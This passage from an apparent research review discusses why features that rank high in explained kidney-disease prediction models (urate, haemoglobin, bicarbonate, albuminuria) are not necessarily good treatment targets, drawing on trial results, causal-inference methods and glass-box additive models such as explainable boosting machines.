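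Simulated patients allow a stricter test of the explanation method because the researchers know the true formula. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) compares the attributions for a fitted Cox model and a boosted model with those for the true survival function in ten simulated scenarios. A mismatch indicates an error in the model or the method, but even matching attributions would not show that real kidney disease follows the same formula.

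Replicating a finding in another hospital tests whether it applies to the disease in general or only to one group of patients. Ma and colleagues' tables show how much features can differ in this respect. The first figure in each cell is for patients who reached kidney failure, and the second is for the others. Age, eGFR and ACR are medians.

| Cohort | Age | Diabetes | eGFR | Urine ACR (mg/g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
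| Yinzhou | 63 and 78 | 34% and 33% | 24 and 55 | 202 and 16 |
| Peking University First Hospital | 67 and 69 | 15% and 21% | 16 and 35 | 982 and 155 |
| C-STRIDE, 39 Chinese centres | 49 and 56 | 28% and 16% | 24 and 36 | 912 and 254 |
| iCaReMe, Chinese registry | 62 and 64 | 59% and 34% | 13 and 38 | 2,252 and 144 |
| UK Biobank | 62 and 65 | 32% and 21% | 39 and 54 | 202 and 14 |

Progressors have lower eGFR and higher ACR than other patients in every cohort. The two groups differ in age by 15 years in Yinzhou but by only two at the Peking hospital, where the difference could easily be due to chance. Diabetes is more common among progressors in three cohorts, about equally common in both groups in Yinzhou, and less common among progressors at the Peking hospital, though that last difference could also be due to chance. These are simple comparisons between patients, so a full replication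 would train the same model separately in each hospital and compare the SHAP rankings. Based on these figures, eGFR and ACR would probably keep their ranks across hospitals, but a high rank for diabetes in one hospital might not hold in another.

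## Predictors tested in treatment trials

A feature can rank high in every hospital and still be a poor target for treatment. Researchers can test whether it is a good target by giving a random half of the patients a drug that changes the feature, then comparing how fast the two halves lose kidney function. They have done this for urate, haemoglobin and bicarbonate, each of which ranks at or near the top in at least one explained kidney model.

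### Urate

Urate, or uric acid, is a waste product that builds up in gout. It had the second-highest mean absolute SHAP value, 14.5% of the total, in the model from *Association of Estimated Pulse Wave Velocity with Chronic Kidney Disease Risk* (September 2026). That model predicts CKD rather than kidney failure, but CKD also tends to progress faster in people with high urate.

*Effects of Allopurinol on the Progression of Chronic Kidney Disease* (Badve, Pascoe and colleagues, 2020) reported the CKD-FIX trial, which gave allopurinol, a gout drug that lowers urate, or a placebo to 369 patients in stage 3 or 4 who had heavy albuminuria or a recent fall in eGFR. Over two years, eGFR fell by 3.33 ml/min a year with allopurinol and 3.23 with placebo. Allopurinol did lower urate. NephJC's *Correlation is Confusion not Causation* (2020) gives a difference of 2.7 mg/dl between the groups, about a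 third of the starting level.

CKD-FIX alone can't settle whether allopurinol slows the decline in kidney function. The researchers had planned for 620 patients, enough to detect a 20% slowing, or about 0.6 ml/min a year. With the patients they had, the confidence interval ran from 1.18 ml/min a year worse to 0.97 better, which includes the benefit they were looking for. About 30% of the allopurinol group also stopped taking the tablets, and *Treating Hyperuricemia* cites a later calculation that the trial would have needed 1,006 patients to allow for this.

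The PERL trial, reported in *Serum Urate Lowering with Allopurinol and Kidney Function in Type 1 Diabetes* (Doria, Galecki and colleagues, 2020), is more informative. It followed 530 patients for three years and measured their filtration rate with an injected tracer instead of estimating it from creatinine. Allopurinol lowered urate by 36%. Two months after treatment ended, the average filtration rate was 61.2 ml/min in both groups. The confidence interval for the difference (1.9 ml/min either way) makes a benefit much above 0.6 ml/min a year unlikely.

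Critics say these trials enrolled the wrong patients, but neither of the following objections applies to both trials. *Uric Acid and Chronic Kidney Disease*, a May 2026 review, points out that urate in PERL averaged only 6.1 mg/dl and that participants had had diabetes for almost 35 years. In CKD-FIX, however, urate averaged 8.2 mg/dl. *Treating Hyperuricemia* argues that the CKD-FIX patients' disease was too advanced for them to benefit, but filtration in PERL averaged 68. A third trial, FEATHER, tested a similar drug in patients with high urate and earlier disease. NephJC considers it consistent with the other two, although its participants' kidney function barely declined, which left little for a drug to prevent. *Allopurinol in chronic kidney disease* (Vargas-Santos, Telles and Castelar-Pinheiro, 2026) reports that KDIGO does not recommend routinely treating high urate without symptoms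 just to protect the kidneys.

### Haemoglobin

Haemoglobin was the second most important predictor of kidney failure in the Taipei model. Chen and colleagues took this to suggest that anaemia may play a significant role in CKD progression, and they cite a heart failure study in which anaemic patients lost eGFR faster. Two large trials had already tested whether correcting anaemia helps.

*Normalization of hemoglobin level in patients with chronic kidney disease and anemia* (2006) reports the CREATE trial, which assigned 603 patients with mild to moderate anaemia to a normal haemoglobin target (13 to 15 g/dl) or a lower one (10.5 to 11.5 g/dl). Over three years, eGFR fell by 3.6 ml/min a year in the normal-target group and 3.1 in the lower-target group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the normal-target group, 127 patients needed dialysis, compared with 111 in the lower-target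 group.

*A trial of darbepoetin alfa in type 2 diabetes* (Pfeffer, Burdmann and colleagues, 2009) reported TREAT, which followed 4,038 patients for a median of 29 months. Half received darbepoetin alfa, which stimulates red cell production, with a target haemoglobin of about 13 g/dl. The other half received a placebo unless their haemoglobin fell below 9 g/dl. The hazard ratio for death or kidney failure was 1.06 (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 1.19). There were 101 strokes in the darbepoetin group and 53 in the placebo group, or about 24 extra strokes per 1,000 patients treated.

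A doctor who aimed for a normal haemoglobin because of its SHAP rank would therefore have exposed patients to a risk of stroke for no kidney benefit. Treating anaemia can have other benefits. Patients in the normal-target group of CREATE felt better, and those on the drug in TREAT needed fewer transfusions. Neither trial tested leaving severe anaemia untreated, and the drug could have harmed the kidneys enough to cancel a benefit of higher haemoglobin. That possibility hardly matters to a patient, since a doctor can't raise haemoglobin without using some treatment.

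### Bicarbonate

Bicarbonate neutralises acid in the blood, and a level below 22 mmol/l usually means that acid is building up (metabolic acidosis). In *Machine learning early risk assessment model for acute kidney injury*, a July 2026 study of critically ill children, bicarbonate had the highest SHAP importance of any feature. Acute kidney injury in children differs from CKD, but bicarbonate also predicts CKD progression in adults. *Efficacy and Safety of Veverimer in the Treatment of Metabolic Acidosis* notes that CRIC participants with bicarbonate below 22 mmol/l had almost twice the risk of progression.

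Trials of sodium bicarbonate have had conflicting results. *Treatment of metabolic acidosis with sodium bicarbonate delays progression* (Di Iorio, Bellasi and colleagues, 2019) reported the UBI study, which followed 740 Italian patients for an average of 30 months. Creatinine doubled in 6.6% of the patients who took sodium bicarbonate and 17.0% of those who received standard care. Fewer patients in the bicarbonate group started dialysis (6.9% against 12.3%), and fewer died (3.1% against 6.8%).

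UBI had no placebo, so patients and doctors knew who was taking bicarbonate. Witham, Band and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical and cost-effectiveness of oral sodium bicarbonate therapy for older patients*, warn that in an earlier trial without a placebo, this knowledge could have affected when doctors started dialysis and how else they treated patients. A doubling of creatinine is harder to influence than a decision about dialysis, which counts in UBI's favour. More patients dropped out of the bicarbonate group than the control group (49 against 30), but this would explain the result only if the dropouts from the bicarbonate group did much worse than the others.

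Witham and colleagues' trial, BiCARB, compared bicarbonate with placebo for up to two years in 300 people aged 60 or over with an eGFR below 30. Thirty-three patients in each group started dialysis or received a transplant, and the bicarbonate group had more adverse events (457 against 400). VALOR-CKD tested veverimer, a drug that removes acid from the gut, against placebo in 1,480 patients. Over about two years, kidney disease progressed in 149 patients on the drug and 148 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 0.99 (0.8 to 1.2).

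The placebo-controlled trials may have failed because they barely changed bicarbonate. By the third year of UBI, average bicarbonate was 26.1 mmol/l in the treated group and 21.9 in the control group. The difference was only about 1 mmol/l in BiCARB and VALOR-CKD. In VALOR-CKD, everyone took veverimer before half of them switched to placebo, and the placebo group's bicarbonate never fell back to its starting level. A blinded trial that kept the two groups 4 mmol/l apart could separate the effect of the dose from the effect of knowing who was treated. *Pharmacological Nephroprotection in Chronic Kidney Disease Patients with Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*, a position statement of the Polish Society of Nephrology, weakly recommends treating acidosis to slow CKD.

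### How a consequence of kidney disease can predict its course

Failing kidneys excrete less urate, so its level in the blood rises. According to POCN, a website for clinicians, urate rises linearly as filtration falls. Failing kidneys also make less erythropoietin, which lowers haemoglobin, and excrete less acid. The Polish society's earlier statement, *Pharmacological Nephroprotection in Non-Diabetic Chronic Kidney Disease*, notes that acidosis becomes more common as CKD advances. All three features can therefore predict kidney failure simply because they reflect damage that has already happened.

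It may seem odd that a model would need them when it already has eGFR. But eGFR is an imperfect estimate, and a second imperfect sign of the same damage improves it. Let $T$ be the true loss of kidney function, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose a creatinine score $C$ equals $T$ plus a random error with a variance of 0.25, and a urate score $U$ equals $T$ plus an independent error with a variance of 1. If everything follows a normal distribution, the best estimate of the damage is

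$$\hat{T} = \frac{4C + U}{6}$$

Each score is weighted in proportion to its precision, which is 1 divided by its error variance. The precision is 4 for creatinine and 1 for urate. The 6 in the denominator is the sum of these and a precision of 1 for the model's information about the average patient.

For a patient with a score of 2 on both, the estimate is 1.67. Interventional SHAP attributes 1.33 to creatinine and 0.33 to urate, which accurately reflects the formula. If allopurinol then lowers the urate score to 0, the estimate drops to 1.33. The kidneys are as damaged as before, but the estimate is now wrong because, with the drug, urate no longer indicates filtration as it did before.

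The attribution would look the same if urate did damage the kidneys. A feature can also be both a consequence and a cause of kidney damage, which remains possible for acidosis.

### Treatments that slow the disease

Renin-angiotensin blockers, SGLT2 inhibitors and finerenone do protect the kidneys. Renin-angiotensin blockers are blood pressure drugs that also lower the pressure inside the kidney's filters. Finerenone blocks the receptor for aldosterone, a hormone that promotes inflammation and scarring in the kidney. Four trials give an idea of the size of the benefit:

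| Trial | Drug and class | Patients | Follow-up | Kidney outcome | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RENAAL | Losartan, renin-angiotensin blocker | 1,513 with type 2 diabetes | 3.4 years | Kidney failure | 0.72 |
| DAPA-CKD | Dapagliflozin, SGLT2 inhibitor | 4,304 | 2.4 years | 50% fall in eGFR, kidney failure or kidney death | 0.56 |
| EMPA-KIDNEY | Empagliflozin, SGLT2 inhibitor | 6,609 | 2.0 years | Progression of kidney disease | 0.71 |
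| FIDELIO-DKD | Finerenone | 5,674 with type 2 diabetes | 2.6 years | 40% fall in eGFR, kidney failure or kidney death | 0.82 |

The ratios cannot be used to rank the drugs, because the trials differ in their outcomes and patients, and nearly everyone in the three later trials was already taking a renin-angiotensin blocker. Doria and colleagues write that these blockers slow relatively advanced diabetic kidney disease, but that evidence of benefit at earlier stages is limited.

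SGLT2 inhibitors protect the kidneys and also lower urate a little. At a hospital that uses them widely, patients whose urate fell might therefore keep their kidney function longer, and a model trained on the hospital's records could learn that pattern. Allopurinol lowers urate much more but does not protect the kidneys.

### Albuminuria as a surrogate outcome

All these drugs reduce albuminuria, which ranks near the top of the features in most kidney models that include it. This makes albuminuria the best candidate for a feature worth treating. If the drugs protect the kidneys by lowering it, trials could use it as a surrogate, a quick measurement used in place of an outcome that takes years.

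In 2019, Heerspink and colleagues pooled 41 trials with almost 30,000 participants. For each 30% reduction in albuminuria relative to the control group, the hazard of serious kidney outcomes was on average 27% lower (interval 5% to 45%). The Kidney Failure Risk Equation predicts a 15% lower hazard for a patient whose ACR is 30% lower. The two numbers are only roughly comparable because the outcomes differ, but they show that a coefficient estimated by comparing patients need not match the effect of treating them. In the pooled trials, effects on albuminuria accounted for about 47% of the variation in effects on kidney outcomes (interval 2% to 96%).

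Mediation analysis estimates how much of a drug's benefit comes through its effect on one measurement. In a pooled analysis of finerenone trials, the reduction in albuminuria accounted for 84% of the kidney benefit. This estimate relies on the assumption that nothing else influences both a patient's albuminuria response and the later course of the disease. That assumption is doubtful because patients with healthier kidneys may both respond better and progress more slowly.

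Lower albuminuria can't fully explain the benefit of SGLT2 inhibitors, because in EMPA-KIDNEY, empagliflozin slowed the long-term loss of eGFR even in patients who had almost no albumin in their urine. Lowering albuminuria also doesn't always help patients. In ONTARGET, a trial with 25,620 participants at high cardiovascular risk, combining two renin-angiotensin drugs kept albuminuria lower than one drug alone did, but more patients on the combination died, needed dialysis or had their creatinine double.

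Researchers still rely on albuminuria to choose which drugs to study further. Doximity, a network for doctors, describes a trial in which adding balcinrenone, a drug related to finerenone, to dapagliflozin lowered ACR more than dapagliflozin alone. The trial lasted 12 weeks, far too short to count cases of kidney failure. Given the pooled evidence, a lower ACR is a good reason to run a longer trial, but it is weaker grounds for predicting how much an individual patient will benefit.

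### A protective drug that raises the predicted risk

SGLT2 inhibitors lower eGFR and ACR, the two strongest features of the Kidney Failure Risk Equation. The early fall in eGFR raises the predicted risk, while the fall in ACR reduces it. In the first two weeks of DAPA-CKD, eGFR fell by 4.0 ml/min with dapagliflozin and 0.8 with placebo. The drug lowered ACR by 29% relative to placebo. Most of the early fall in eGFR reverses when patients stop the drug.

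Take the 65-year-old man from the equation's worked example, with an eGFR of 30 and an ACR of 300 mg/g. Suppose that after he starts the drug, his eGFR is 27 and his ACR is 210:

| Feature | Before | After | Term before | Term after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eGFR | 30 | 27 | +0.6803 | +1.0143 |
| ACR (mg/g) | 300 | 210 | +0.2556 | +0.0948 |
| Age and sex | 65, male | 65, male | +0.2255 | +0.2255 |
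| Sum | | | +1.1614 | +1.3346 |

The fall in eGFR adds 0.334 to the log-hazard and the fall in ACR subtracts 0.161, so his predicted hazard rises by 19% and his five-year risk rises from 22.3% to 25.9%. Each term is a Shapley value, so a SHAP chart would correctly show that eGFR raised the score. The drug would have to lower his ACR by 52% to cancel a three-point fall in eGFR.

The result also holds with the smaller effects of empagliflozin in EMPA-KIDNEY. An early eGFR fall of 2.1 ml/min and a 19% reduction in ACR would raise the man's predicted hazard by 15%. The early fall in the trial was about 6% of the starting eGFR. If the fall is proportional to starting eGFR, he would lose 1.8 ml/min, and his predicted hazard would still rise by 11%.

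His actual outlook has improved. In DAPA-CKD, the hazard ratio for kidney failure was 0.64. If that ratio applied to him for five years, his risk would fall from 22.3% to about 15%, but the equation gives 25.9%. The equation was fitted to data from patients whose eGFR was low mainly because they had lost working kidney tissue. It assigns the same risk to an eGFR of 27 when the cause is a drug easing the pressure in the kidney's filters.

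After the first two weeks of DAPA-CKD, patients on dapagliflozin lost 1.7 ml/min of eGFR a year and those on placebo lost 3.6. At those rates, and with the difference in ACR unchanged, it would take about ten months for the treated man's score to fall below what it would have been without the drug. The score would be most misleading if a doctor recalculated it a month after prescribing.

### Drugs as features

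Many models also use the patient's drugs as features. Doctors don't prescribe at random, so a drug's attribution reflects who receives it as well as what it does. *The impact of SGLT2 inhibitors on uric acid levels*, an August 2026 study of patients with heart failure, used SHAP to explain a model that predicted who was taking these drugs. Creatinine and urate contributed most to the predictions, and patients with higher values were more likely to be on treatment. A model trained on the same records to predict kidney failure would therefore be learning from treated patients whose kidneys were worse to begin with.

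Suppose a drug cuts everyone's risk of kidney failure by 30%, and doctors give it mostly to patients with high albuminuria:

| Patients | Treated | Kidney failures | Untreated | Kidney failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High albuminuria | 400 | 112 (28%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Low albuminuria | 100 | 7 (7%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 119 (23.8%) | 500 | 80 (16%) |

The drug helps in both rows, but kidney failure is more common among treated patients overall. A model without albuminuria would attribute extra risk to the drug, a problem called confounding by indication. Including albuminuria solves it in this example, but in practice doctors also respond to things the records leave out, such as swollen legs or how quickly a patient seems to be declining.

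Adding more features can create a different error. If the laboratory measured ACR after the patient started the drug, the lower ACR already reflects part of the drug's benefit, so the model will attribute that part to ACR and only the rest to the drug. With eGFR, the error is in the opposite direction. Of two patients with an eGFR of 27, the one on an SGLT2 inhibitor probably has more working kidney tissue, so the drug may look better than it is.

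A model may also have too few treated patients to learn from. Chen and colleagues included SGLT2 inhibitors among their features, but only 801 of the 29,677 patients took one. At the cohort's average rate, about 18 of them would have reached kidney failure.

Records can also make a drug look beneficial. In *Assessment of allopurinol use in patients with chronic kidney disease*, an April 2026 study of 80 patients, four of the 40 who did not take allopurinol reached stage 5 within two years, compared with none of the 40 who did. Given the trial results, allopurinol is unlikely to explain the difference. The number of allopurinol patients in stage 4 also fell from 15 to seven between the first two recorded visits. CKD seldom improves that much, so some of these patients may have had a temporary dip in kidney function at the first visit.

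### Methods for treatment questions

Randomised trials are the most reliable way to measure a treatment's effect, because only chance decides who receives it. Their reliability still depends on patients taking the drug and staying in the study, as CKD-FIX showed, and on the treatment changing its target enough, as VALOR-CKD showed. Each trial measures the average effect for the kind of patient who enrolled.

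When no trial exists, researchers can use medical records to imitate one. In target trial emulation, they first write the protocol of the trial they would run, including who could join, which treatments to compare and when follow-up starts. They then find patients who met those conditions when the treatment decision was made, and adjust for whatever influenced the choice of treatment. Fixing the start date prevents the common mistake of counting patients as treated before they began the drug, when they had to survive that period to receive it. The method assumes that the records contain every important reason for the decision, and that similar patients received each of the treatments.

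A Swedish study shows how much the results of an emulated trial depend on the assumption about the records. Fu and colleagues (2021) used data on 10,254 patients with advanced CKD to emulate a trial of stopping renin-angiotensin blockers. They estimated that 55% of patients would die within five years if they stopped, compared with 41% if they continued, but that fewer would need dialysis or a transplant (28% against 36%). The STOP-ACEi trial then randomly assigned 411 patients to stop or continue. After three years, eGFR and the number of deaths were similar in the two groups, and kidney failure was slightly more common among those who had stopped (62% against 56%). Doctors in Sweden had probably stopped the drugs in patients who were sicker in ways the adjustment missed. If so, some of the apparent reduction in dialysis occurred because patients died before they needed it.

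Mendelian randomisation uses inherited differences instead of prescriptions. Some gene variants slightly raise urate for life, and children inherit them from their parents by chance. *An update on the genetic architecture of hyperuricemia and gout* compares this to a clinical trial in which people are randomly assigned to groups at conception. If urate damaged the kidneys, carriers of these variants should have more CKD. Jordan, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *No causal effects of serum urate levels*, found no sign that they do. *The genetics of gout*, an August 2025 review, describes the genetic evidence as consistent with the allopurinol trials.

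The method fails if a variant also affects the kidneys in another way, which geneticists call pleiotropy. *SGLT2 Inhibitors and Uric Acid Homeostasis* notes that this is hard to rule out for urate, because researchers are still learning what the genes involved do. A July 2026 study, *Purine-Metabolism Reprogramming Associated with Failed-Repair Proximal Tubule States in the AKI-to-CKD Transition*, reached the opposite conclusion to Jordan and colleagues. After correcting for outlying variants, it found that higher urate raised the odds of CKD by 14%. But it also found that a variant in the gene *GCKR* influences both urate and eGFR. The gene helps control how the liver handles sugar, so it could affect the kidneys without involving urate. A small effect of lifelong high urate would not strictly contradict trials that lasted two or three years, but the trials provide more direct evidence for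 a doctor deciding whether to prescribe allopurinol.

Causal prediction models estimate a patient's risk under each treatment option. The simplest kind multiplies an untreated patient's hazard by the hazard ratio from a trial. For the 65-year-old man, this calculation gave a risk of 22% without dapagliflozin and about 15% with it. The calculation needs test results from before he started the drug. It also assumes that the patients used to develop the equation were not taking a similar drug, and that the relative benefit is the same for him as for the average participant in DAPA-CKD.

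More flexible models let the relative benefit vary from patient to patient. Researchers can fit them to trial data, but they need far more patients to estimate differences in benefit than to estimate the average benefit. Each patient either takes the drug or doesn't, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so researchers can check the predictions only for groups. For example, they can test whether trial participants with a large predicted benefit gained more from the drug than those with a small one.

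## Glass-box models and their risk curves

When doctors treat high-risk patients more intensively, the records reflect the benefit of that treatment, and a model trained on them can wrongly associate a dangerous condition with low risk. This error is hard to notice in a neural network but easier to find in a glass-box model, which is simple enough for a person to read the whole calculation. One widely used kind is the generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature.

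### One curve per feature

For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, the formula is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a constant, $f_j$ is the curve for feature $j$, and $f_{ij}$ is an optional term for a pair of features, which software can draw as a heat map. The Kidney Failure Risk Equation has a similar form, but its terms are all straight lines. A curve could stay flat above an eGFR of 60 and rise steeply as eGFR falls below 30.

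The explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research, learns these curves with boosted trees. *Explainable artificial intelligence toward usable and trustworthy computer-aided diagnosis of multiple sclerosis* describes the procedure. The program fits a small tree that can split only on the first feature, adds a small part of the tree's correction to that feature's curve, and moves on to the next feature, cycling through all the features many times. Because each step is tiny, the order of the features hardly matters, and the model tends to spread a shared effect across correlated features. The program then looks for pairs of features that help explain the remaining errors. It also repeats the training on resampled patients to give each curve error bars.

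The height of a curve at the patient's value is that feature's contribution in log-odds. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) presented a model of this type that predicted death from pneumonia. Its age curve was at about −0.27 for patients under 50 and +0.35 at age 86. Added to the log-odds of the cohort's 10.9% death rate, these contributions give risks of about 8.5% and 14.7%.

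The software shifts each curve so that its average over the training patients is zero. In a model without pairwise terms, the curve's height at a patient's value is therefore the feature's interventional Shapley value for that patient, with the training patients as the reference population. A doctor can also read from the curve how the prediction would change if systolic pressure fell from 135 to 120, which a single attribution does not show.

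Correlated features can still make a curve misleading. If two standardised blood tests always had the same value, curves with slopes of +2 and −1 would give the same predictions as two curves with slopes of +0.5. A doctor might conclude from the falling curve that a high result was protective. *ADHAM* (Ketenci, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Glasgow Coma Score, a measure of consciousness whose overlapping components can distort one another's curves. It reduces the problem by training each feature's curve separately.

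### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. On one dataset, neural networks had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But another system in the project learned readable rules, and one of them was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

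The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent home the people who most needed that care.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to correct it but could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression for use with patients.

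Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. Their model again predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. It also predicted a lower risk for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. The curves also showed how hospitals had recorded the data. Heart rate was recorded as zero for 91% of patients, and nobody had a value between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered normal rates as zero.

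They also built a model of hospital readmission within 30 days, trained on 195,901 patients. In that model, 100 to 200 outpatient visits in a year lowered the predicted risk. Many patients with that many visits were on dialysis and came to the hospital once or twice a week, so their visit counts reflected regular care.

The readable models were about as accurate as the others:

| Model | Pneumonia death, AUROC | Readmission, AUROC |
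|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost, a boosting method | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| One curve per feature | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Curves and pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

Papers still disagree about the EBM's accuracy. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes it as comparable to XGBoost and random forests, while a 2026 study from Ontario, *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score*, describes it as giving up accuracy for explainability. The answer probably depends on the data, since an EBM cannot represent interactions among three or more features. A glass-box model can also have too many terms to read in full. The readmission model had more than 4,000, so Caruana and colleagues showed only the few that contributed most to each patient's risk.

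### Treatment rules in the curves

Asthma is a yes-or-no feature. A laboratory value can give a more detailed record of treatment, because doctors often start treating at a particular number. Suppose that the untreated risk of death rises by five percentage points for each extra mg/dl of creatinine, while treatment holds it at 15%. Treatment would help everyone above 3 mg/dl, but the guideline says to start at 5:

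| Creatinine (mg/dl) | Untreated risk | Observed risk, strict rule | Share treated, loose rule | Observed risk, loose rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | 15% | 0% | 15% |
| 4 | 20% | 20% | 25% | 19% |
| 5 | 25% | 15% | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 30% | 15% | 75% | 19% |
| 7 | 35% | 15% | 100% | 15% |

If every doctor follows the rule exactly, the observed risk of death climbs to almost 25% just below a creatinine of 5 mg/dl and then drops to 15%. If doctors follow it loosely, the curve has a hump instead of a sudden drop. Either way, patients with a creatinine of 4 mg/dl die more often than they would if doctors treated all of them.

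In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) searched hospital data for such patterns. They trained EBMs to predict death and tested each curve for jumps and humps. To test a jump, they replaced it with a straight line and compared how well the original and altered curves fitted the outcomes. To find humps, they looked for places where a rising curve began to fall. They ignored valleys, because many measurements have a healthy range in the middle.

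In the pneumonia data from 1987 and 1988, risk rose rapidly as blood urea nitrogen increased from 30 to 40 mg/dl, then stayed level up to 80. The underlying risk probably rises smoothly, so the plateau suggests that doctors treated patients above about 40 differently. The change was sharper in men than in women.

Lengerich and colleagues then compared three sets of intensive care records from one hospital system, collected over three decades. In the oldest set, risk rose steeply as urea nitrogen increased from 20 to 35, then stayed roughly level up to 100. In the newest, urea nitrogen had little effect on risk. They attribute the change mainly to better treatment, although the model could also have assigned some of the effect to a correlated feature.

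The creatinine curve changed in the opposite way. In the newest records, which cover 76,540 hospital stays, the risk of death peaked at a creatinine of 3 to 5 mg/dl and fell sharply above that. This peak was more pronounced than in the previous set. Use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis for very ill patients, rose sharply at 3 mg/dl and again at 6 mg/dl. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that dialysis and closer monitoring probably saved many of the patients with the highest creatinine, and that doctors might save more lives by using them at lower levels.

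That is plausible, but the same hump could have other causes. A patient on long-term dialysis may arrive in intensive care with a creatinine of 8 that is usual for them, whereas a sudden rise to 4 can be a sign of shock or severe infection. Frail patients also tend to have lower creatinine because they have less muscle. Neither explanation implies that earlier dialysis would help. STARRT-AKI, a large randomised trial of starting dialysis earlier in critically ill patients, found no reduction in deaths. A hump in a risk curve is a good reason to look at how doctors treat those patients, but not enough to justify changing the threshold.

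In a model of kidney failure, a treatment rule could also affect the risk curve through the outcome, because the outcome includes starting dialysis, which is a decision. If a clinic usually started dialysis when eGFR reached 10, the curve could jump there even though nothing sudden had happened in the kidneys.

Whether a jump is visible depends partly on the software. Caruana and colleagues found that splines, a traditional way of fitting smooth curves, missed detail that their trees picked up. *DNAMite* (2024) reports a similar problem in heart failure data, where two other additive models produced overly smooth curves for body mass index. Without smoothing, DNAMite's own curve was too jagged. A doctor could miss a real treatment threshold if the curve is too smooth, or see a false one if it is too jagged.

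### Additive models in kidney research

Researchers do not seem to have published an explainable boosting machine for CKD progression. The studies of progression in *Applications of Machine Learning for Early Diagnosis and Prognosis* use methods such as XGBoost, random forests, logistic regression and neural networks. *Development and internal validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, an April 2026 study of dialysis risk in stages 3 and 4, applies SHAP to a random forest. Although the title describes the model as interpretable, a random forest is not a glass-box model.

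The closest example concerns acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. In *Explainable Boosting Machine approach identifies risk factors for acute renal failure*, Körner, Sailer and colleagues (2024) studied 3,572 intensive care patients in Tübingen, Germany, 848 of whom had the condition. They trained their EBM on 80% of the data and tested it on the other 20%, and it had an AUROC of 0.88. They also trained boosted trees and a random forest, and used SHAP to compare feature rankings.

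One of the four most important features was brain surgery, which lowered the predicted risk. Only 5% of the brain surgery patients had acute kidney injury, compared with 34% of the other patients. Brain surgery does not protect the kidneys. Many of the brain surgery patients probably needed intensive care only for monitoring after the operation, while the other patients included people with septic shock and liver failure.

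The blood pressure curves can also be interpreted in more than one way. Predicted risk rose when central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, was above 10.7 mmHg. But Körner and colleagues averaged each patient's readings over the whole stay, including some taken after the kidneys had failed. Failing kidneys retain fluid, which can raise venous pressure, so the kidney injury may have caused the high readings.

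A mean arterial pressure below 60 mmHg was strongly linked to kidney injury, while one above 65 was not. Intensive care doctors commonly use drugs to keep this pressure at 65 or above, so the threshold may partly separate patients who responded to treatment from those who did not.

An additive model of CKD progression would need to account for differences in follow-up, which existing methods can do. A DNAMite curve can show a feature's contribution to the log-odds of an event within five years, which is easier to use in a clinic than a contribution to the hazard. Training such a model on the Taipei or CRIC data would allow a direct comparison with boosted trees, and doctors could check its curves for jumps at the boundaries between CKD grades.

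### Repairing a curve

Whether a curve that reflects treatment is suitable depends on its use. Caruana (2022) pointed out in a lecture that the original pneumonia model suits a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it for treatment decisions. The insurer wants to know how many patients will die with their usual care, while a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know the risk without that care.

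The most direct fix is to redraw the curve. Lengerich and colleagues estimate that patients with asthma have 20% lower odds of death, which would lower a patient's predicted risk from 10.9% to 8.9%. Setting the asthma term to zero would return the prediction to 10.9%. That is still too low if asthma patients without intensive treatment are at higher risk than average, but the data do not show how much higher the term should be.

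*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program that lets doctors edit a model's curves on a screen. A doctor can select part of a curve and drag it, flatten it, draw a line across it or force it to rise. The program recalculates the model's performance, shows which kinds of patients the edit affects, and records each change so that users can reverse it.

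A physician on the team used it on a model trained on 26,564 children to predict who would receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physician removed a peak in risk at a body temperature of about 96°F, flattened a dip between 103 and 104°F, and smoothed several dips at higher temperatures. The physician worried that a child might die because their temperature fell in one of the dips and the model raised no alarm.

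These edits may well make the model safer, but they could also erase true findings. The outcome was treatment, so the dip at 103 to 104°F may accurately show that doctors waited to see whether drugs would bring the fever down. The performance display can't show whether an edit is right, because its data come from the same treated patients. Correcting for a treatment effect will therefore often make the model look less accurate.

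A monotonic constraint prevents a curve from switching between rising and falling. GAM Changer applies this constraint with isotonic regression, which changes the curve as little as possible and gives more weight to values shared by many patients. Suppose a creatinine curve gives +0.8 to 300 patients with moderately high values and +0.4 to 100 patients with very high values. Requiring the curve to rise would give both groups the weighted average, +0.7. This raises the predicted risk for the sickest patients but lowers it for the other 300. The new value is also not an estimate of what would happen without treatment.

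Some curves should both rise and fall. Low and high body temperature can both be signs of sepsis, and in the Taipei study low blood pressure predicted death, so a constraint that forced the risk to rise with either measurement would remove useful information. If the software applies the constraint during training, the forbidden effect may shift to a correlated feature. For example, if the risk has to rise with creatinine, the urea curve might fall at values typical of patients on dialysis. Applying the constraint after training avoids this, although any pair term that includes creatinine may still contain part of that effect.

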